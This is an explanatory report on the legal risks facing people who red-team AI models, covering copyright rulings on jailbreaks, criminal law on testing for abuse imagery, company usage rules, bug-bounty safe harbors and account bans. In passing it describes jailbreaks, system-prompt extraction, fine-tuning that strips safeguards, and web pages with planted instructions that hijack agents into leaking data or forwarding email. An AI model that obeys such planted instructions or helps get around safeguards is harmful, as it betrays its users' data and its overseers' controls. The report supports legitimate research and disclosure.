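Testers worried about the penalties because a copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a court counted every jailbreak prompt as a separate act, a study that used 10,000 of them would expose its researchers to at least $2 million in damages.

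Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses for three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss requested one for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics backed the petition and widened it to "AI trustworthiness research".

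The opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would cover disc players. The Register addressed this concern by considering only AI services that run on a company's own servers. She saw no sign that section 1201 had hindered research on models that people download.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she then recommended refusing the exemption, saying testers didn't need it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted all her recommendations. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial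 Rulemaking* (2024).

The reasoning is more useful to testers than the result. The Register went through three kinds of barrier.

The first was the login. A password check is a classic access control, and hacking it may well violate section 1201. But the researchers had described opening a new account after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts have held that entering valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the person had no right to use them. The Register agreed, but added in a footnote that she wasn't approving of the conduct.

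The Register didn't think rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, control access to a work, since they only require users to limit their own requests. One supposed way around them was to wait longer between requests, which OpenAI's own documentation recommends.

The third was the safeguards themselves. The Register considered filters, system prompts and training, and found that none of them requires a user to supply anything like a key. A "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through. Safeguards also often fail when no one is attacking them, as in an experiment she cited where OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content.

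Even if a safeguard did count as a lock, she doubted that a jailbreak prompt would count as breaking it, because the system processes it like any other prompt. She thought adding strings of seemingly random characters to a request was the example most like traditional circumvention, but even those strings might not bypass the model's training any more than a clever question does. She also thought a claim over fine-tuning, further training that can wear down a model's safeguards, would face several problems, including that harmless fine-tuning sometimes has the same effect by accident.

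This is the most detailed official US answer to whether a refusal counts as a barrier to access, although it concerns copyright law and not the CFAA. The same act can be treated differently under the two laws. For example, opening a new account after a written order to stay away is a problem under the Justice Department's CFAA policy, but probably isn't circumvention under section 1201.

### What the refusal left open

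The Register's main point was that testers lose access because a company controls its own servers and closes their accounts, and an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't reopen them. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) had pointed to *Masterkey*, a study whose researchers kept their tests of the Chinese chatbot Ernie small because they feared suspension. The Register accepted that account rules had limited the study but saw nothing connecting those limits to copyright law. OpenAI's "hacking" allegation against the Times didn't persuade her either, because OpenAI hadn't clearly linked it to section 1201.

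The Register also thought that an unnecessary exemption could backfire by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law. That's a fair worry, but the exemption's supporters lost something too. A tester can show a judge an exemption, which is a regulation, whereas the Register's reasoning is an opinion that courts can disagree with, based on what she repeatedly called a thin record. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which is in the Hacking Policy Council's camp, welcomed the clarification but warned that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption or copy protection for AI research that isn't about security.

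The government was also divided. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the petition. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits, but thought a jailbreak that gets a model to reveal its system prompt would be circumvention if the model had been trained to keep the prompt secret. Testers are vulnerable here because a system prompt is a text that someone wrote before the tester asked for it, and it may be copyrighted.

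In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used a medical professional's credentials to gain access and prompt injection to extract the system prompt. OpenEvidence brought a trade secret claim as well as claims under the hacking and copyright laws. A good-faith tester is very different from a rival looking for business secrets, but a tester who publishes a company's full system prompt could face some of the same claims.

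NTIA also asked the Register to read the existing security research exemption as covering at least some AI testing, arguing that biased or infringing output might be a security flaw. She declined. The exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, so agreeing would not have helped people who test a company's servers without permission. She wrote that dropping this requirement would be a "dramatic expansion" and would require her to consider who pays for the computing that uninvited testers use.

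She was more sympathetic to the research itself. She thought that if testing did use copyrighted software in a way that would otherwise infringe, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the researchers.

The next round has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due on August 24, 2026. On October 28 the Office grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

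The Copyright Office intends to renew the security research exemption, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed's partial list of the ten classes includes captioning, smart TVs, video games and repair, but nothing on AI research. If none of the unlisted classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it will have to wait for the following cycle. The Office did confirm that another exemption lets academics at nonprofit institutions break digital locks, within limits, to compile training data for AI models.

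Companies are still trying to use section 1201 against people who collect data from websites. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201* that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit over the scraping of its search results but left Google free to refile.

### When the output itself is illegal

A tester who makes a model produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by doing so. US federal law bans producing and possessing such images and has no exception for testing. It covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and altered pictures of an identifiable one. A separate statute, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images that are legally obscene. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* points out that this statute does not exempt images just because no real child exists.

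The Constitution limits these laws. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) analyzes the limits, which matter mostly for images that depict no real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images, and section 1466A avoids the same problem by requiring obscenity. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them stand. The government appealed.

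A tester can't know before an image appears whether it will be obscene or resemble a real child, and she is producing it, not just possessing it. Federal law gives people a defense to possession if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That defense helps someone who comes across an image by accident, but a serious test involves many attempts, repeated after every fix. A tester runs some risk even if the model refuses every request, because attempting the crime is also an offense.

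Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while the people they imitate don't. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, tells companies that law and ethics limit what they can generate in a test. Pfefferkorn argued in a New York Times op-ed, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which scares companies away from testing.

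She wants Congress to create a safe harbor, and according to Newser she compares the situation to the years before the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. Arkansas's possession law has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to create a safe harbor for good-faith prevention work and to clarify their rules on attempts.

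These proposals mainly cover companies that test their own models, so an outsider checking a company's claims would probably still have no protection. Someone who publishes a modified model to show that its safeguards can be removed could also risk prosecution over what users generate with it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) counts researchers who release models among those who face this risk.

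The United Kingdom chose to protect only approved testers. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill under which ministers could designate AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), as authorized testers. These testers could, without committing an offense, check whether a model can produce abuse images. The government said the change would also let them test for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The IWF had reported that its confirmed cases of AI-generated abuse material more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426.

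Ministers have to choose the testers and settle the safeguards before anyone can rely on the amendment, so passing the bill wouldn't by itself make a test legal. The same bill makes it a crime to possess or supply AI tools designed to generate such images.

The case for restricting testing to approved people is one of the strongest for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The output harms real children if it uses their likeness, an exemption open to anyone would give collectors an excuse, and a few organizations can probably do most of the testing. This restriction leaves out ordinary users who come across the problem in a public product. They can report it anonymously to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), but they shouldn't repeat the prompt to confirm it or save the image as proof.

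### Microsoft's suit against a group that sold access

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. According to its complaint, they used keys stolen from customers to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models. They then allegedly sold this access to others, along with software for getting around the safeguards. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of them, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said people had used the resold access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

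Microsoft relied on the CFAA, section 1201, trademark law and the federal racketeering statute, which targets organized criminal schemes. It also brought claims under Virginia law for interference with its property and business relationships.

Most of these claims wouldn't apply to a typical tester. A subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account hasn't stolen a key, run a business with accomplices or sold anything to customers. The group's product was worth buying because it bypassed the safeguards, but Microsoft's clearest hacking claim rested on the stolen keys. A tester who uses a leaked key, or who sells a working jailbreak tool to anyone who pays, is somewhat closer to the group's position, even if she also reports what she finds.

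The section 1201 claim may be weaker than it looks, because a stolen key is still valid and most of the district courts that the Register cited wouldn't treat using one as circumvention. Microsoft's claim would be stronger to the extent that it could also show technical tampering.

### Hacking laws outside the United States

Many testers live outside the United States or test companies based elsewhere. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The offense carries up to two years in prison, even if the tester causes no damage. The Act has no defense for research in the public interest.

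British law also protects people who have some permission less than American law does. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee who looked up accounts outside her work, the House of Lords held that permission to see some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. The Act's definition of access includes using a program and having it produce output. A prosecutor could try to argue that a subscriber has permission for some uses of a model and not for others, though treating every breach of a usage policy this way would be a stretch. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the tester knew she had no permission, and a string of refusals from the model might help to show that.

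In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was working on a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. Security companies had campaigned for one for years, and the House of Lords had debated similar amendments to a data bill the previous winter, but they were not adopted. A defense built around vulnerabilities would suit someone who hijacks an AI agent through a planted web page, but would be a poor fit for someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist answers.

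Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025 and in force since April 2026, added an exemption to Portugal's cybercrime law for acts that would otherwise count as illegal access or interception. To qualify, a researcher must aim only to find vulnerabilities she didn't create and to improve security by disclosing them. She can't seek payment beyond her normal professional income. She must report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and she has ten days after the fix to delete any data she obtained. The law rules out some methods, including phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a service.

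Belgium adopted a similar exemption in 2023 and revised it in a 2024 law. Researchers there don't need permission from the system's owner, but they must act without intent to harm and do no more than is necessary. They must send a first notice within 24 hours of finding a flaw and a fuller report within 72 hours, and they need the national cybersecurity center's agreement before publishing. Germany's justice ministry drafted an exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that month and the bill lapsed.

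Portugal and Belgium both adopted these rules in laws that carry out the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which encourages governments to reduce researchers' exposure to criminal charges. Unlike Britain's plan for testing illegal images, neither country's law limits the protection to people approved in advance. But researchers must report to the authorities to get the protection, so it would be difficult for them to claim it while staying anonymous to everyone.

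Both exemptions concern security, and neither mentions bias or harmful output. But a tester who checks whether a Portuguese bank's chatbot gives women worse advice may not need an exemption. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems only requires countries to criminalize illegal access when the offender bypasses a security measure, and asking a chatbot ordinary questions from one's own account doesn't bypass one. A jailbreak is harder to classify. Treating the chatbot's safeguard as a security measure would help the tester claim the exemption, but it would also help a prosecutor argue that she broke in.

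## What do company rules forbid, and what do safe harbors promise?

Most testers will never face a hacking charge, but anyone who opens an account agrees to the company's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok) all forbid jailbreaking without their approval. Some companies offer a safe harbor, but it usually covers ordinary security bugs and leaves out much of what AI testers look for.

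### What the rules forbid

AI companies decide for themselves which uses to forbid. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers it examined published such rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Muir and colleagues compared five providers' terms as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially.

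OpenAI probably has the widest ban on testing. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as terrorism, weapons and gambling. The ban on unsolicited testing is unusual because it forbids a purpose. Someone who asks ChatGPT ordinary questions about drug doses to see whether the answers could hurt a patient is doing unsolicited safety testing, even though she hasn't circumvented any safeguards.

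OpenAI doesn't define the phrase. The same document allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" in a passage about training rival models, so a professor who compares how accurately several chatbots answer medical questions is probably fine. But benchmarking is hard to separate from safety testing, and a professor who counts the dangerous answers may be doing both.

OpenAI can make exceptions for specific partners, based on who they are, what they propose to do and what precautions they will take. Each exception covers only that partner and that use, so a tester can't rely on somebody else's.

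OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to people who use ChatGPT as individuals, also forbid bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" and extracting output automatically. The ban on automatic extraction hinders anyone who wants to measure how often a safeguard fails, since that can take thousands of prompts, which are impractical to type by hand. Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models do so under separate business terms.

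Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from intentionally getting around the company's guardrails, whether by jailbreaking or by prompt injection, without prior authorization. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks the policy's versions, dates the current one to November 12, 2026. Someone who asks Anthropic's model Claude plain questions and records biased answers hasn't bypassed a guardrail. Anthropic also invites users to report biased or harmful output and says that running into a block isn't in itself a violation. But its content bans apply however the user got the content, so a tester who simply asks for a conspiracy theory about a named politician, and gets one, may have broken the rule on disinformation.

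The policy also exempts security research, but only from its rules on breaking into computers and networks. The exemption protects someone who uses Claude to look for security holes in her own company's website, or in another system whose owner has agreed. It doesn't cover jailbreaking Claude, which the policy bans in a separate section on abuse of Anthropic's platform.

SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". "Adversarial prompting" presumably includes failed attempts. The company exempts members of an official red team and people with its written consent from its rule against circumventing safeguards. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required the company's "official blessing", which would have been harder to prove.

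Grok is also available inside the social network X, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) leave that version to X's own terms. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reported that X's draft terms for 2026 count attempts to bypass its controls as misuse, including through jailbreaking or "prompt engineering", while the 2024 terms had no such clause. Prompt engineering usually means wording a request carefully. X forbids it only as a way around its controls, but that could easily include a tester rewording a refused question.

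### How the companies compare, and what has changed since 2024

Companies revise their rules often, so the dates in the table matter. The entries for Google and Meta and the description of OpenAI's safe harbor come from Longpre and colleagues' March 2024 comparison and may be out of date. A dash marks a question that neither the usage rules nor that comparison answers.

| Company and date of rules | Jailbreaking | Exception for testers | Safe harbor | Who judges good faith |
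| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2026 (safe harbor: March 2024) | Forbidden | Approved partners, case by case | Security bugs and academic research on model safety | – |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (safe harbor: May 2026) | Forbidden | Prior authorization | Security bugs only | Anthropic alone |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Forbidden | Official red team or written consent | None in its acceptable use policy | – |
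| Google, March 2024 | Forbidden | No clear exception | Security bugs at most | – |
| Meta, March 2024 | Forbidden | No clear exception | Security bugs only | Meta alone |

The 2024 comparison also included Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Longpre and colleagues found that the safe harbors then on offer covered traditional security problems, like getting into someone else's account, but not jailbreaks or getting a model to write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester was acting in good faith. The researchers objected that this gave companies an easy way to stifle honest research. A company that disliked a finding could decide that the tester had acted in bad faith, and the tester would have no one to appeal to.

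Meta's control extended to models that people download. According to Longpre and colleagues, the license for Llama 2 ended if someone used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property. A tester who runs a model on her own computer needs no account, but she may still lose her license to use it.

OpenAI read an early draft of the comparison and widened its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous, and it hasn't become much clearer since. OpenAI's current usage policies and terms of use make no exception for academics, and OpenAI refers people who report security flaws to its bounty program's page for the detailed rules. An academic who relied on the 2024 wording would have to argue that a specific promise to researchers outweighs a general ban on unsolicited safety testing.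 The argument is reasonable, since courts often read contracts that way, but few academics would want to be the first to try it.

Anthropic has changed less. In its bounty policy of May 7, 2026, it still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, the same wording Longpre and colleagues quoted two years earlier. It says it will generally presume good faith if testers follow its guidelines, which is useful because the guidelines are fairly concrete. For instance, testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and they must not keep any data they collect.

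Some of the guidelines exclude people no matter how carefully they test, including anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. Anthropic also requires bounty hunters to open their test accounts with an email address that HackerOne supplies, and to label their traffic with their HackerOne handle. This lets the company tell testers from attackers during the test. The handle can be an alias, but the requirement still rules out testers who don't want their tests linked to each other.

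The biggest changes since 2024 are OpenAI's public bounty for some safety flaws and HackerOne's safe harbor specifically for AI research, both outside the usage rules.

### A safe harbor, clause by clause

In January 2026, HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that any company running a program on HackerOne's platform can adopt. It contains the four protections that testers usually ask for. Other companies have written their own versions, and the differences between them show how much each clause matters.

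The first clause declares the research to be authorized. It is probably the most valuable clause, because the main CFAA offenses depend on a lack of authorization. If a system's owner authorizes good-faith testing in advance, a tester who keeps to the conditions has a strong answer to a lawsuit and a good one to a prosecutor. GitHub's *Bug Bounty Program Legal Safe Harbor* is more explicit than most. It calls research under its policy "authorized" under the CFAA, the DMCA and other computer laws, such as California's hacking statute.

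Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, but the safe harbor in its bounty policy doesn't explicitly authorize that research. A bounty hunter has permission to test what the company has asked her to test, but she has to infer this from the rest of the policy. She might prefer an explicit statement she could show a judge.

The second clause deals with circumvention. GitHub waives any DMCA claim for getting around the technological measures that protect its applications. HackerOne makes a wider promise that the company won't sue or report good-faith researchers, including for bypassing measures that protect the AI system. The Register of Copyrights doubted in 2024 that a jailbreak counts as circumvention, but courts can disagree with her, and an honest company gives up almost nothing by granting the waiver. The promise not to report anyone may matter more to a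 nervous tester than the waiver does.

The third clause waives the company's rules for good-faith research. Without it, a company could authorize a test under hacking law and still claim that the tester had broken her contract. Companies that adopt HackerOne's safe harbor exempt good-faith research, "on a limited basis", from any relevant restriction in their terms of service or acceptable use policies. IBM's *Safe Harbor Policy* (2025) waives any IBM terms that conflict with the policy's standard for good-faith research.

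A waiver like this helps with accounts only indirectly, by preventing the company from citing the research as a breach of its terms and a reason to close an account. Many companies can still close accounts for other reasons. OpenAI can suspend anyone whose use could cause "risk or harm", and SpaceXSI can do it for no reason where the law permits. Longpre and colleagues therefore drafted a separate promise, the technical safe harbor, to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. HackerOne's statement doesn't include such a promise.

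Under the fourth clause, the company supports a tester if someone else sues her. For example, a man might sue a tester for publishing a chatbot's false accusation against him to show that the chatbot defames people. A company that had adopted HackerOne's text would "take steps to make known" that she had been doing good-faith research, if she asked and it had the information. It wouldn't have to pay for her lawyer or any damages she owed. IBM makes much the same offer.

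Even this modest help is better than the terms some ordinary users accept. SpaceXSI's terms require users to defend the company against claims arising from their use of the service or their violations of its rules, and to pay its losses and legal fees. If the man in the example also sued the company, the company could try to make the tester pay these costs. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organizations, although that could include a university.

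### What counts as good-faith AI research

All four protections depend on the definition of the research. HackerOne's statement adapts the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, with two changes that help AI testers. Its definition covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a hiring model's bias toward men would qualify. It also omits the word "solely", which in the department's version could be a problem for a journalist who also wants a story. The tester must still use what she learns primarily to promote safety or security.

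The statement lists conduct that may fall outside the definition, such as withholding findings until someone pays for them, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competitor.

HackerOne takes a very different view from Anthropic on who should judge whether a tester acted in good faith. Its guidance to companies argues that no organization should decide unilaterally that a tester acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices in the field. It also says a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. This is good advice, but the safe harbor statement itself doesn't include it. The statement also doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute, so a determined company could still go to court, where a judge would have to decide what good faith means.

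The statement has other gaps. It covers research that the tester has "reported to us while this program is active", so a journalist who publishes without telling the company first probably isn't covered. A tester who tries a hundred jailbreaks without success has no flaw to report, and it's unclear whether she should send the company her negative results to make sure she is covered.

Adopting the statement also doesn't change a program's scope, according to HackerOne, so a company could display the badge for AI research while leaving its chatbot off the list of systems that researchers may test.

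The statement covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. A bank whose customer service chatbot runs on Claude, for example, controls the chatbot's instructions and its connection to customer records, and can authorize tests of those, but it doesn't control Claude. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy, including the ban on jailbreaking, to the end users of products that contain Claude, so a tester with the bank's permission might still be breaking Anthropic's rules. It's doubtful whether those rules bind someone who never opened an account with Anthropic, but the bank did accept them, so a careful tester would ask whether the bank has cleared the test with Anthropic.

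It is hard to find out which AI companies have adopted the statement. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the statement, though it listed Anthropic among its customers. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy of May 7, the fields for the AI safe harbor and for HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research are both empty. The older safe harbor was marked as true in the record for the disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed that day. The empty fields don't prove that Anthropic refused either safe harbor, and the company may have adopted one or both since.

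HackerOne turns on the older safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor. Once a company opts in, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. Testers can look for the badge on each program's page.

### Unpaid, out of scope and still forbidden

A bounty's scope lists what a company will pay for, but people often mistake it for a list of what testers may do. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty illustrates the difference. The company launched it on March 25, 2026, for problems that could cause real harm but aren't security holes in the usual sense.

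Most of the program concerns AI agents. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of planted text that hijacks a stranger's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, as long as the attack works at least half the time. The threshold presumably filters out flukes, since a model can respond differently to the same text. But it also excludes attacks such as a planted web page that hijacks one agent in ten, which would be very useful to a criminal if thousands of agents visited it.

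OpenAI will also pay for ways to evade its account bans. Its terms of use forbid circumventing restrictions on the service, so a tester who works on this needs the third clause of a safe harbor, which lets the bounty's rules override the ordinary terms.

OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. It runs private, application-only campaigns for some serious jailbreaks, such as those involving biological threats. Outside those campaigns, it may consider a flaw case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that unlocks dangerous instructions could meet the first condition but fail the second, because fixing it may require months of retraining.

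OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023, when it excluded model safety problems from its first bounty. It wrote on the program's page, quoted by TechTarget, that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and needed broader research. The exclusion is sensible, because paying for every rewording that got past a filter would soon exhaust a company's money or staff. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* also excludes jailbreaks, so someone who finds one in ChatGPT shouldn't expect OpenAI to assign it a reference number in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws.

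OpenAI's bounty excludes jailbreaks, and its usage policies still forbid looking for them. Someone who finds an ordinary jailbreak in ChatGPT therefore gets no money and can't cite the bounty as permission. OpenAI nevertheless encourages people to report such problems through other channels.

Anthropic's arrangement has the same tension, because someone has to make Claude misbehave before anyone can report a jailbreak. The company's main public bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (things the model makes up). A separate program accepts jailbreaks that unlock hacking help. Anthropic asks anyone who encounters a jailbreak to email the company enough detail to reproduce it.

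If the bypass was accidental, the sender hasn't broken the ban, which covers only intentional bypassing. If she did it on purpose, she is sending the company evidence that she broke its rules. She could argue that a company that asks for reports has agreed to the testing behind them. Anthropic could answer that its policy requires *prior* authorization and that its safe harbor is for research that follows the bounty policy. Most companies that want reports have good reason not to punish the people who send them, but the tester is still relying on the company's good sense, since its written promise doesn't clearly cover her.

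### When a tester may publish

Safe harbors generally come with limits on publication. Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it then goes further, asking testers not to disclose the details of a flaw, or even that it exists, until they have the company's written confirmation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to finish promptly, but it sets no date after which a tester can publish without confirmation. On a strict reading, publication could be delayed indefinitely if the company never gave confirmation.

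Other policies set a waiting period before testers can publish, but they differ on when it starts. In the model policy that Longpre and colleagues drafted, testers keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report. IBM asks testers to wait a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", and recommends waiting until at least 30 days after a fix is public. IBM's rule works well for ordinary software, which it was written for, but it would work badly for a flaw like prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix, because the 30 days might never begin. For AI flaws, a period that runs from the report is fairer to the tester, though some details will come out while the attack still works.

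Invitation-only programs can be even stricter. People accepted into OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* sign a nondisclosure agreement, which is a separate contract.

A tester who publishes earlier than an ordinary disclosure policy allows loses the safe harbor, because the company promised it only to people who follow the policy, but she hasn't necessarily broken any law. The threat of losing it gives the company little leverage over jailbreaks if the policy doesn't cover them, because the tester probably never had the safe harbor, and the request to wait for confirmation may not apply to her either. A company that wants to influence when people publish jailbreaks would do better to bring them under the policy.

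In one generous term, Anthropic says that testers are free to report similar flaws to other organizations and that it will never try to restrict this. This freedom is useful because the same jailbreak often works on several developers' models. A tester would still need some care to warn a competitor about a flaw without disclosing that Claude has it too.

### What no company can promise

A company can give up its own legal claims, but federal and state prosecutors can bring charges even if it objects. Longpre and colleagues think guaranteeing protection from prosecution may require a statute. A company's public authorization still helps, because prosecutors would often find it hard to prove that the access was unauthorized. Authorization doesn't help when the crime doesn't depend on permission, as with generating child sexual abuse material.

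If a test involves child sexual abuse material, even the promise not to report a tester may not hold. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all commit to reporting such material to the authorities or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse, and US law requires online services to do so. Anthropic makes its whole safe harbor subject to its own legal obligations, which would also include obeying a court order to hand over a tester's records.

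Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic reserves the right to rewrite its policy at any time, but the version in force when a tester discloses a flaw continues to apply to that flaw. A tester halfway through a long project has no such assurance, which is a reason to report early.

The most practical difficulty is that testing an AI agent tends to involve several companies. A tester might put hidden instructions on her own web page, have her own ChatGPT agent read the page, and watch whether it forwards her email to a second address that she also owns. This harms nobody, but the test runs through OpenAI's agent, a web host and an email provider, and the email provider may well forbid automated access or hidden forwarding. For tests of agents that use outside tools through MCP, a common connection standard, OpenAI requires testers to comply with the third parties' terms. HackerOne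 warns that a safe harbor adopted by one company doesn't bind third parties. To be fully covered, the tester would need a promise from each company whose system the agent touches.

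## What happens when a tester's account is suspended?

A suspension usually starts with software. OpenAI scans users' text and behavior with classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known illegal ones. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff then assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a similar process, in which rules and thresholds trigger automated actions while people audit the classifiers and decide edge cases. For services covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic also takes reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

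### From a flag to a ban

A flag can have milder consequences than a ban. According to a summary by NeuralTrust, a security vendor, OpenAI monitors GPT-5.6 with a fast classifier that detects conversations about hacking or biology and a second model that checks whether the reply violates policy and blocks it if so. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as hacking-related, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reruns it on the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back. A tester who missed the switch would be collecting results from Opus 4.8 instead of the model they meant to test.

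OpenAI also sends warnings for some violations. In September 2024 it sent one to Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's bug bounties for flaws in generative AI. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) reproduces the form email, in which OpenAI accused the user of circumventing safeguards and warned that further violations could mean losing access to its o1 model. Users were getting these warnings after asking o1 how it reasoned, and some said that just asking about its "reasoning" was enough.

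A ban notice may explain very little. A user who lost his account in December 2025 posted the email in *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025). The email said that OpenAI had identified "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted", but didn't name the activity. He thought the ban was a mistake because the email arrived shortly after an identity-check page crashed.

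OpenAI's help page lists the usual reasons for deactivating an account, such as scams, hate, account sharing and getting around access restrictions. It also lists failing to complete an identity check, which OpenAI requires of some users. A pseudonymous tester who won't show ID can therefore lose her account even if she never typed anything forbidden.

### Why testers look like attackers

A tester's best prompts are ones that a real attacker might send. Testers and attackers differ mostly in what they do with the reply and whether they report it to anyone, and a classifier that receives only the prompts has no information about either. Reviewing the whole account may even count against the tester, because testers, like determined attackers, tend to send many versions of the same request and continue after a refusal.

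A tester could say in the prompt that she is doing research, but an attacker can type the same sentence. Human reviewers help somewhat, and OpenAI says it uses them partly because automated systems can miss the context of what they flag. But a reviewer who reads every message can't tell from them whether the tester is writing a paper or selling the output.

A company could also keep banning researchers by mistake without noticing. Suppose one in every hundred accounts flagged for jailbreaking belongs to a researcher. If the company bans every flagged account, 99% of its bans will be correct, even though it will have banned every researcher whose account was flagged.

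Anthropic bans so many accounts that people probably can't examine most of the bans closely. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 600 people working eight hours a day, weekends included. Many of these bans presumably need little judgment, since Anthropic bans accounts created in countries it doesn't serve. But an unusual case could easily go unnoticed among them.

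Two posts on OpenAI's user forum describe the kind of mistaken ban one would expect. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says he lost his account after pasting in the résumés of applicants for offensive security jobs. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a developer says OpenAI banned him in June for using the coding tool Codex to scan his own team's app for security holes. Both say OpenAI rejected their appeals. The posts give only the users' side, and a real attacker might post something similar. But the recruiter's explanation is plausible, because a résumé for such a job would be full of hacking terms.

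### The documented cases

Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public interest research, and they thought Midjourney had suspended the most. They described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, despite its rules. They withheld most of the details, so nobody else can check whether the suspensions were unreasonable.

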